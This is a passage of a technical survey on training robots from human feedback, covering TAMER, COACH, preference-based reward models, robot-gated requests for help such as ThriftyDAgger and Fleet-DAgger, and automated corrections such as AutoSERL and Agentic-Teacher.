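Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 trained it on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris learners cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. The best comparable result from earlier methods that learned in a similar way was about 50 lines after 120 games. Other automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first few hundred games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further.

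The results were less dramatic in Mountain Car, where TAMER outperformed a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts and then performed about the same. In both tasks, approval helped the learner start quickly but didn't give it the best final performance.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used simple linear models, which couldn't learn from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced them with a neural network that took two screen images (51,200 numbers) as input, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Before collecting any feedback, they trained part of the network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers, which left much less to learn from people. They also stored every score people gave and trained the network on it repeatedly.

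Nine people each trained a learner for 15 minutes and gave on the order of 1,000 scores. On average, the learners overtook their trainers' bowling scores after seven minutes and an expert player's score by the end. Six of the nine learners ended up bowling better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in that time. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed, and earlier work had found that they did badly at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps. Bowling suits this kind of teaching because it has only four actions and a person can easily see whether a throw was good.

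The assumed delay between an action and its score also mattered in the experiment. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the action that decided the throw. Warnell and colleagues spread each score evenly over roughly the previous four seconds, which puts more than half the credit on actions at least two seconds old. The learners did worse with a delay curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, which puts only about 1% of the credit on those actions. However, at 20 decisions a second, the roughly four-second window contains about 76 decisions, most of which had nothing to do with the result.

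### Why approval is not an ordinary reward

TAMER deliberately maximises only the approval it expects a person to give its next action, instead of giving the person's scores to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as its reward. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes TAMER as a short-sighted form of reinforcement learning.

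Knox and Stone's reason is that a person who scores an action has already thought about its consequences. An operator might approve when the robot arm straightens the plug because a straight plug is likely to go in later. The electrical signal in the connector task, by contrast, rewards only the final connection. An algorithm adds up all the future reward it expects from such a signal. If it did the same with approval, it would count the same consequences more than once.

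People also approve more than they disapprove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or Mountain Car. For 45 of them, the positive scores added up to more than the negative ones, and for the other person the two were equal. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their learners couldn't clear ten lines a game.

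A small loop shows why this is a problem for a far-sighted learner. Suppose a robot starts at square A, next to square B, which is next to the goal. The trainer gives 1 point for each move towards the goal, including the last one, and −0.5 for a move away from it. The attempt ends at the goal, so the points end there too. At square B, the robot can finish and collect 1 point. It can also turn back to A, return to B, and keep going round, which earns 0.5 points per lap before discounting:

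| Discount factor | Value of finishing from B | Value of circling forever from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

With a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the robot does best by never reaching the goal. To change this at 0.99, the trainer would have to give more than 24 points for the last move, and at 1 no finite reward is enough. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The drink-forever policy in Booth and colleagues' experiment had a similar cause, but people had written those rewards in advance.

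Knox and Stone tested this with 19 models of human approval from the Mountain Car trainers. They used each model as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm and varied the discount factor. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. With 0.99, 18 of them did. The cars that failed collected more predicted approval than the ones that succeeded.

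Those trainers had taught a short-sighted learner, and people might score a far-sighted one differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained a robot in a 30-square maze, with the discount factor set beforehand to one of five values. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The robot reached the goal all five times significantly more often at 0 than at 0.9 or 1, although the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. The trainers did adapt, and at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. A trainer in the 0.9 group said only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 approval models still contained at least one loop with a positive total.

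A short-sighted learner avoids such loops, but the trainer has to guide it move by move, because its model of approval describes which actions to take and doesn't separately represent the goal. If something later blocks the usual route, the learner has nothing to indicate what it should be trying to reach.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) kept the learner far-sighted, at least in the maze, by making the task continuous from the robot's point of view. Reaching the goal moved the robot back to the start, and it kept receiving approval. In the small loop above, a full run would then earn 2 points for two moves, compared with 0.5 for turning back, so the robot would prefer to finish. People successfully trained robots this way with a discount factor of 0.99. Some evidence also suggested that these robots learned where the goal was, not only how to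 get there.

This worked because the algorithm could update its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times between moves. In larger tasks, the states an algorithm updates are usually mostly those near its recent experience. When Knox and Stone restricted updates this way, the surplus of praise again caused problems, even in the continuous version.

### Rewards for what comes next

People also use scores to convey information that the algorithm isn't designed to use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send a positive or negative message at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to make the message about that object. The instructions described these as feedback messages.

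Many people used rewards for specific objects as instructions. When Sophie faced a shelf with an empty bowl or tray on it, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty object at least some of the time. No correct sequence of actions leads to an empty bowl on the shelf, so they were very unlikely to be praising something Sophie had done. They apparently wanted her to pick the object up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards for the last object Sophie had used.

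A standard algorithm credits such a reward to past actions. If Sophie has just put the eggs down in the wrong place and someone rewards the bowl to draw her attention to it, the algorithm learns that putting the eggs there was good. Changing the delay window can't fix this, because the action the person means hasn't happened yet. A later version of Sophie accepted guidance as well as feedback.

Thomaz and colleagues found the same surplus of praise as Knox and Stone, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

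The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as training went on. People said they gave more once they realized their feedback was working. This timing doesn't suit the algorithm, which benefits most from early rewards.

### Praise that depends on the learner

A teacher may praise a beginner for something they would ignore in an experienced student. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this idea by asking people to score a virtual dog as it walked to a goal. The dog's final route was equally mediocre for everyone, but its earlier routes had been better, worse or about the same. People tended to praise the final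 route if the dog had been getting better and to criticise it otherwise.

The same action in the same state can therefore get different scores, which means that there is no fixed function $H(s,a)$ for TAMER to learn. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the scores are closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage, defined as

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the learner then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

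Suppose the robot arm is above the socket, where moving down is worth 1 and moving sideways is worth 0. An untrained policy that moves down 20% of the time has an average value of 0.2, so the advantage of moving down, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, is 0.8. Once the policy moves down 95% of the time, moving down is still worth 1, but the average has risen to 0.95, so the advantage is only 0.05.

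MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses the person's score $f_t$ as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the parameters should move to make the action more likely. A positive score moves them in that direction, a negative score moves them the other way, and a score of 0 leaves them alone. If the arm's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of moving down, and $\alpha$ is 1, then a score of 0.8 raises the chance of moving down from 20% to about 32%. Later, a score of 0.05 leaves the 95% almost unchanged.

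TAMER can react badly to the same trainer. If the scores for moving down fall from 0.8 to 0.05, its predicted approval for moving down also falls, perhaps below that for another action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, points out that a learner can forget good behaviour in this way. How serious this is depends partly on how the algorithm treats silence. The TAMER that played Tetris skipped moments without feedback and showed no clear signs of forgetting, though most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game. The version in Knox and Stone's maze experiments treated silence as a score of 0, so a trainer who stopped praising a good move would lower the predicted approval for it.

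MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of the five but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages, first establishing simple behaviours and then combining them. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so most people might not get the same results.

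The advantage isn't a perfect description of human scores either. Advantages always average 0 over the policy's own choices, so if trainers' scores were advantages, their praise and criticism would roughly cancel out. They didn't for 45 of the 46 trainers Knox and Stone studied. In theory COACH can tolerate a constant surplus of praise, because the extra policy updates cancel out over many actions. In a two-minute session they may not, and the surplus then strengthens whatever the robot happened to do.

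### Choosing between two clips

With comparisons, people don't have to decide how many points an action deserves or press a key at the right moment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$, a network that gives each step a number. It predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

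$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

If the scores for the steps in clip 1 add up to 3 and those in clip 2 add up to 2, the model predicts that 73% of answers will favour clip 1. If the totals are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the network so that the answers people gave become more probable. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

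A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses $\hat r$ as an ordinary reward. Unlike TAMER, it adds up future rewards, so it can discover behaviour that nobody has shown or scored. Here the comparisons produce the reward, whereas the designers in Muslimani and colleagues' Lunar Lander study used them to check a reward they had written by hand. Developers later used the same formula to train language models on people's preferences.

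Comparisons avoid the surplus of praise, because a person who prefers one clip has to reject the other. But they don't determine whether the average step earns a positive or a negative reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves the formula's predicted probabilities unchanged, as long as the two clips are equally long. In a task that ends at a goal, the sign of the average reward can decide whether the learner hurries to finish or circles forever. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they averaged 0. They also hid the ends of Atari games from the learner, so that it experienced one continuous game. They hid the ends to avoid giving away information about the task, but the same change helped Knox and Stone's robots.

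With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, though it learned to play most of them to some extent. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Collecting comparisons throughout training is important because early clips show an untrained policy, and a reward model trained only on those has to extrapolate to more skilful behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them, so the rallies became very long. The learner can move away from the data used to train its reward model, just as a cloned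 policy can drift away from its demonstrations. It may also find behaviour that only looks good in a short clip.

The method requires modest human effort, but the model needs a great deal of practice. Warnell and colleagues point out that it ran on the order of 10 million steps in a simulator while interacting with people, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand. At ten decisions a second, a real robot arm would have to run continuously for more than eleven days to complete 10 million steps.

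PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced both the practice the learner needed and the number of comparisons people had to make. Before people compare any clips, the learner explores on its own to reach as many different states as it can, so that even the first pairs show varied behaviour. Like HIL-SERL, PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm. Each time new answers change the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the stored steps so that the learner doesn't train on outdated scores.

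In PEBBLE, a person taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with the earlier 900. The two results come from different trainers with no common test of what counts as a good backflip, so the saving may not be exactly eighteenfold. Most of PEBBLE's other tests used a simulated teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so they left out the effects of a person getting bored or hesitating between two equally poor attempts.

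### What a minute of a person's time provides

Zhang and colleagues describe the choice between kinds of guidance as a trade-off between how much information the learner gets and how much effort the person makes. A rough way to compare them is to count the bits of information that a person could provide in a minute. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit, and a choice between four carries two. Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 67 scores a minute. Christiano and colleagues' participants took three to five seconds per comparison. For demonstrations, suppose that a person makes ten decisions a second and has four actions to choose from, as in Bowling:

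| Input | Number per minute | Most information per minute | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | About 67 | 67 bits | Which recent action the person meant |
| Comparisons | 12 to 20 | 12 to 20 bits | Which part of the clip made the difference |
| Demonstrated actions | 600 | 1,200 bits | Whether the learner will ever be in those states |

These are upper limits, and the one for demonstrations is especially generous because people who steer something usually repeat the same action for a while. If the demonstrator makes only one new choice a second, the limit falls to about 120 bits. Mistakes also lower all three limits. If one answer in ten is wrong, a yes-or-no answer carries only about half a bit.

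Demonstrations are therefore likely to give the most information per minute when the person can do the task well, which fits the practice of starting with 20 or 30 of them. But they show little about how to outperform the demonstrator. In Bowling, Deep TAMER beat the best earlier method, which had learned from demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues take this as a sign that scoring works better when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. The two methods also used different algorithms, so the kind of feedback may not explain the whole difference.

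The choice between scores and comparisons depends on the learner's circumstances. Scores can change its behaviour within seconds, so they suit a robot that learns in real time without a simulator. A person can make comparisons later from recordings, and the reward model can then score millions of steps that nobody watches. One reward model trained on 700 comparisons scored 10 million steps, or more than 14,000 per comparison.

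Recent work with real people has done little to settle which form of feedback is best. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people gave feedback to train robots and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people. Only 20 of the 199 records they found qualified. These studies used preferences, ratings, corrections, demonstrations and mixtures of them, and no format was generally preferred. Ten of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The most common measure of feedback was how much of it people gave.

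Coroiu and colleagues' own experiment suggests that this is a poor measure. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates that a robot carried away, and they rated whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The system asked some participants for a rating after every third crate, while the rest opened the rating window whenever they wanted. Prompted participants gave an average of 9.2 ratings each, 93% of them positive. The others gave an average of 5.2, 78% of them positive.

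When nearly every answer is the same, each one carries little information. At those rates, a prompted rating carries at most about 0.37 bits and a voluntary one about 0.76, which comes to 3.4 bits per session with prompts and 4.0 without. The voluntary ratings also corresponded more closely to people's answers in a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues found no clear difference in mental effort between the groups, though the study was too small to rule one out.

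The prompts may have done badly partly because they appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, when people had a reason to be pleased with it, rather than when it had passed too close to someone. Voluntary ratings were also limited because some people never give any, and Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four further participants for this reason. The ratings also didn't train the robot, so participants couldn't see whether their feedback made a difference. In Sophie's kitchen, seeing that difference had led people to give more feedback.

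## Which of the thousands of decisions should a person look at?

A robot arm makes 36,000 decisions in an hour of practice. A person working at the pace of Deep TAMER's trainers could score about 4,000 of them, or one in nine. If each answer took ten seconds, they would get through 360, or 1%. The gap is wider for faster systems. *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records manipulation at 30 frames a second, or 108,000 frames an hour.

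One way to cope is to judge larger pieces of behaviour. With 30-second attempts, the numbers look like this:

| What the person judges | Number in an hour of practice | Number a person could judge in an hour | Decisions behind each judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 36,000 | About 4,000 | 1 |
| Pairs of two-second clips | 900 | 720 to 1,200 | 40 |
| Subgoals, four per attempt | 480 | All of them | About 75 |
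| Whole attempts | 120 | All of them | 300 |

A person comparing pairs of clips can roughly keep up with one robot. If they judge whole attempts instead, they have time to spare, since they only need to glance at the socket at the end. But the larger the piece they judge, the more work remains in assigning credit to individual decisions.

Subgoals are a reasonable compromise when a task has natural stages. To stack cubes, for example, a robot picks up a cube, moves it above another, puts it down and moves its arm away. If someone marks the third stage as failed, the search narrows to perhaps 75 decisions. It can narrow to the wrong ones, though, because the robot may drop a cube at the third stage after gripping it badly at the first.

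Judging everything in larger pieces also spreads a person's attention evenly, although most decisions in a decent attempt don't need any. The alternative is to ask for single actions or short takeovers only where they are likely to help. In a human-gated system such as HG-DAgger, the person finds those places by watching, while in a robot-gated system, software monitors the attempt and calls the person.

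### Novelty and risk

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help when the situation is unlike anything in the person's data or when the attempt looks likely to fail.

To measure novelty, they used disagreement within an ensemble, as Kelly and colleagues had with HG-DAgger. They trained five networks on different random samples of the person's actions, so nothing forces the outputs to match where there are no data. If an action has $d$ components, such as movement along each axis, the novelty of a state is the average variance across the networks:

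$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_k\left[\pi_k(s)_j\right],$$

where $\pi_k(s)_j$ is component $j$ of the action that network $k$ proposes.

For risk, they trained another network, $\hat Q_{\mathcal G}$, to estimate the discounted probability that the current policy will reach the goal. The risk is then

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q_{\mathcal G}(s,a).$$

They set the discount factor to 0.9999, so a risk of 0.3 means roughly a 70% chance of success.

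The novelty test and the risk estimate cover each other's weaknesses. One task was to thread a ring over a peg. Every demonstration passes through the position just above the peg, so the five networks agree there and novelty is low. But a small error there wedges the ring against the side, which the risk estimate can catch. When a position is far from all the data, the risk estimate is itself a guess, so only the novelty test is useful.

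The user sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing $\alpha$, the share of steps at which they are willing to receive a request. Suppose the robot has visited 10,000 states and $\alpha$ is 1%. The algorithm sets the novelty threshold at the value that only 100 of those states exceed, does the same for risk, and recalculates both after each attempt. This saves a lot of manual tuning. But the thresholds are relative, so a policy that fails most of the time can start out with the same target rate of requests as one that rarely fails. Because $\alpha$ applies to each test separately, the total rate can also exceed $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the novelty test triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and the risk test at 0.79%.

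Returning control to the robot deliberately requires stricter conditions than asking for help. The risk has to fall below the median for the states visited so far, and the robot's proposed action has to be close to what the person is doing. Without this gap between the thresholds, control could switch back and forth every few steps.

### What the budget buys

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on the ring task in simulation. The robot learned from 30 demonstrations, then practiced for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. They compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger and with two methods that are also robot-gated, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. With SafeDAgger, the robot hands control to the person when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger does the same but keeps the person in control for longer.

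| Method | Takeovers in training | Steps under human control | Training attempts that succeeded | Success afterwards without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy and limited interruptions, but it didn't reduce the person's total work. The person controlled 42% of the practice steps, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger, because the strict rule for handing back control made each takeover last about 49 steps instead of 14. A 1% budget for requests is therefore a poor measure of how much work the person does.

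Whether this is a good trade depends on what an interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the average number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching, measured in steps. On the figures above, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if each switch costs more than about 61 steps. That is six seconds at ten decisions a second, which is plausible for someone who has to leave other work and make sense of a half-finished attempt. The formula also leaves out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching without touching the controls, so it flatters the human-gated method.

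The extra human actions may also explain part of the better policy, since they gave ThriftyDAgger more corrections to learn from, but they probably don't explain all of it. A version that used only the risk test collected 2,555 steps of human control, more than HG-DAgger did, and reached 49%. A version that used only the novelty test also reached 49%, from 936 steps.

The advantage over HG-DAgger didn't hold on a harder block-stacking task, where ThriftyDAgger reached 52% and HG-DAgger 56%. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 tests and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Cloning the 25 original demonstrations never worked on that task. So the robot's requests for help were about as useful as interventions timed by a person watching it, and the main benefit is that nobody has to watch.

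### One person, several robots

That benefit grows with the number of robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to look after three simulated robots, all doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they didn't play the game because they had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in.

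In sessions of equal length, the robots completed 9.2 insertions on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. People also found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 21 and 18 with the other robot-gated methods. They rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as the most demanding and frustrating. HG-DAgger required them to follow three robots at once, and SafeDAgger interrupted them 22 times a session, often about situations that seemed nearly identical.

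These sessions also give a rough limit on how many robots one person can handle. With ThriftyDAgger, participants made about 179 actions in 350 time steps, so three robots took up about half of one person's time. At the same rate, six robots would take up all of it, even if their requests never overlapped. In practice, requests would overlap, and the queue would get long with well under six robots.

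A larger fleet therefore needs a way to choose between robots that need help at the same time. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt by Swamy and colleagues to do this for a single operator. Swamy and colleagues' software learned a model of the operator's preferences as that person supervised four robots, then used the model to help the same person supervise twelve.

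Fleet-DAgger extends the problem to several supervisors overseeing a group of robots. The robots share one policy, so a correction to one of them improves the rest. At every time step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that no one is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

The version that did best, C.U.R., gives first priority to robots that have failed and can't continue, then to robots whose networks disagree, and then to robots that seem likely to fail. At the start of training, however, it leaves failed robots unattended. An untrained robot that someone stands up will probably fall over again, so the supervisors' time is better spent showing other robots what to do.

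Hoque and colleagues compared the methods by return on human effort,

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward}}{1+\text{human time}},$$

where $M$ is the number of supervisors and $N$ the number of robots. If two methods lead to the same number of successes and one takes half as much human time, its score is about twice as high. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, C.U.R. scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives and always completed more tasks. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, its lead was smaller and it also caused more failures that required a reset. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for the policy, so that each prompt reset only gave a robot another chance to drop the cube.

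The supervisors in these simulations were programs, and the set-up suited them better than it would suit people. Hoque and colleagues assumed that a supervisor always understands the situation and can move between robots instantly, which amounts to setting $L$ to 0 in the earlier formula. A supervisor had to stay with a robot for at least five steps, which is half a second on an arm that makes ten decisions a second. A person could barely recognise what is on the screen in that time.

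Hoque and colleagues also ran a physical test in which four robot arms pushed cubes and two people helped over the internet. C.U.R. still came out ahead, but by a small margin. They think one reason is that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The policy learns to be uncertain in the same situations, so it requests help when either push would do.

### Asking when progress stalls

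A simpler approach than judging the novelty or risk of each state is to track the learning curve and ask for help when it stops rising. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method that requests help when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. SPARQ has a fixed total of requests and waits after each one, so it can't use them all in a single period of poor performance.

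In a simulated cube-picking task, reinforcement learning without help reached 61% success. SPARQ reached 100% with half as many requests as a learner that asked at every step. A learner that asked at random also reached 100%, with slightly fewer requests than SPARQ. The experiment suggests that half the help was enough on this task, but provides no evidence that the timing of the requests mattered.

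The task was also hardly sequential. Each action was a target position for the gripper, and the learner that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, which implies that a typical attempt lasted one or two decisions. Muraleedharan and Anamika accept that the task was easy enough for random requests to work and expect progress to be a better guide on harder ones. They may be right, but a flat learning curve shows only that something is wrong, not which of an attempt's 300 decisions the learner should ask about. On a longer task, SPARQ would probably need to be combined with something like the novelty and risk tests.

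### What being asked does to people

A request takes a second or two to answer in a simulation, but a person also has to put up with being asked. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes three ways for a robot to time its questions while someone teaches it: at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invites one. Amershi and colleagues report that the robot that asked at every turn learned faster than one that let the teacher choose the examples. But people found the exchange one-sided and annoying. Some said they had lost track of what they were teaching, and others said they had begun to "turn their brain off".

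A teacher who has stopped thinking gives worse answers, which can cancel out the benefit of well-chosen questions. This is a reason not to measure a method only by how much it learns per question. A teacher alerted by a chime also sees the middle of an attempt without the beginning.

Human-gated systems avoid this problem, because the person has watched the attempt from the start. They also fail less often, at least with one robot. During training on the ring task, all 83 of HG-DAgger's attempts succeeded, while 10 of ThriftyDAgger's 86 failed even though someone was ready to help. On block stacking, HG-DAgger failed in 1 of 125 attempts, ThriftyDAgger in 9 of 120 and SafeDAgger in 41 of 68. Some of these attempts may have run out of time while the person was in control, but a robot-gated system can clearly fail without calling anyone, for example when all five networks make the same mistake.

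These figures understate how hard it is to keep watching carefully. Under HG-DAgger, the sessions with three robots lasted only about 13 minutes, and people still complained. Nobody in that study had to stay alert for a whole shift while a nearly finished policy failed once an hour. A robot-gated system is likely to do better in those conditions because it doesn't rely on a person to notice each failure.

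Whether a person should watch or wait for the robots to ask for help therefore depends on the number of robots and how much harm a missed failure would do. With one robot and expensive parts, a person should probably watch. With several robots and failures that a reset can fix, the robots should ask for help. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions can reduce costs, but withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety or stop it from finishing the task. This is a weakness of any score that divides success by human effort, because a system can raise the score by asking for less help even while more attempts fail.

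### Automating the takeover

If software can decide when a robot needs help, perhaps it can also provide the help. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that operators commonly step in during HIL-SERL training when the arm hovers around one spot, moves away from the target because its value estimates are wrong, heads for an obstacle, or gets stuck against the object.

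Their system, AutoSERL, handles these with geometric rules and one recorded demonstration. A window slides along the recorded path as the attempt goes on. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner moves the gripper to within 5 mm of it. If the arm is close to the object and has made almost no progress along the path for 20 steps, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that makes contact.

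These takeovers go into the training data, as a human operator's would. Once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten takeovers, the system switches them off permanently, which lets the policy improve on the demonstration. One policy learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a clumsy demonstration that took 99. When Liu and colleagues left the takeovers on throughout training for a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then got worse.

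AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 tests faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks that involved hanging an object on a hook, taking 25 to 35 minutes against 48 to 70. The two took equally long to learn to insert a plug and to open a drawer, and HIL-SERL was faster at learning to insert a USB connector, at 6 minutes against 8. The same learning algorithm with 20 demonstrations but no interventions, trained for as long as AutoSERL, failed all 50 tests on four of the six tasks. Interventions are therefore needed on these tasks, but they evidently don't have to come from a person.

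In these comparisons, the objects always started in the same place, which is ideal for a system that pulls the arm towards one fixed path. Liu and colleagues also varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each direction, and AutoSERL still did better than training without interventions. But they acknowledge that one demonstration can't show how to recover when a task can go wrong in many ways. UniIntervene, another 2026 system, uses many recorded attempts to learn how to recover, but it also becomes less reliable when a failure is unlike the ones in its data.

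In AutoSERL, people still record the demonstration, mark two recovery points on it, and tune the distances that trigger a takeover. They also label each attempt as a success or a failure, which provides the reward. A person therefore reviews about 120 attempts an hour (the bottom row of the table) instead of 36,000 decisions (the top row).

### Letting a coding agent write the corrections

AutoSERL's rules are fixed in advance. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead used a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to work out a correction for each kind of failure. The learner was a pretrained vision-language-action model in simulation.

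The agent starts with 50 attempts per task and reviews the videos and recorded actions of the failures. For each failure, it tries to find the moment that caused the problem, which may come well before the failure is visible. If the robot drops an object while placing it, the agent may trace the drop to an unstable grip. It then groups similar failures and writes a program that takes over from the chosen moment and finishes the task. It tests the program on one failure, then on two more, and then on the rest of the group, revising the program whenever a test fails. The successful runs become training data.

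An agent that chooses which decisions to look at after an attempt has ended has an advantage over a supervisor watching in real time. The outcome is already known, so the agent doesn't have to predict trouble. It can also return to the same moment repeatedly, because a simulator can restore an earlier state.

With the corrections, average success rose from 79.4% to 87.8% on one set of ten tasks and from 80.4% to 90.6% on another. Retraining the model on its own successful attempts gave 81.4% and 85.2%, so the corrections helped more than extra practice data did. On three harder kitchen tasks, the original model never succeeded and so had no successful attempts to learn from, but the corrections raised its success rate to 30%.

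A correction can succeed at the task and still be poor training data. In one experiment, a model trained on the raw recordings of successful programs had a 0% success rate. The programs moved so smoothly and repetitively that the recordings covered only a narrow range of situations, and the model couldn't recover from its own small errors. Adding random disturbances to the movements raised success to 81%, which fits the earlier theory on demonstrations under noise. Removing frames without movement raised it to 89%, and discarding recordings that were too unlike the model's existing behaviour raised it to 95%.

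People don't have to watch the robot, diagnose failures or demonstrate corrections, but they do have to build the simulation, connect the tools for vision and motion planning, supply a library of example skills, and write a check that recognises success. Because it needs this check, the method only works for tasks whose results a program can verify. On a physical robot, someone or something would also have to reset the scene and replay the attempt up to the chosen moment for each test of a new program, which Teng and colleagues identify as an unsolved problem.

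### Keeping the person and removing the robot

In SteerUMI, a person does the task without the robot. The operator wears a headset and folds a shirt or stacks cubes using two handheld grippers built like the robot's own. Meanwhile, a server runs the current policy on the operator's camera images to predict what the robot would have done. Predictions come back after about 0.3 seconds, or nine recorded steps, and the system compares them with what the person did in the meantime.

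Since there may be several good ways to continue, the policy makes $M = 10$ predictions $\hat a^{(m)}$ for each step. The system then scores the person's action $a$ by

$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} d(\hat a^{(m)}, a) - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m\ne n} d(\hat a^{(m)}, \hat a^{(n)}),$$

where $d$ is a distance between actions. The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the person, and the second gives the policy credit for having more than one option in mind.

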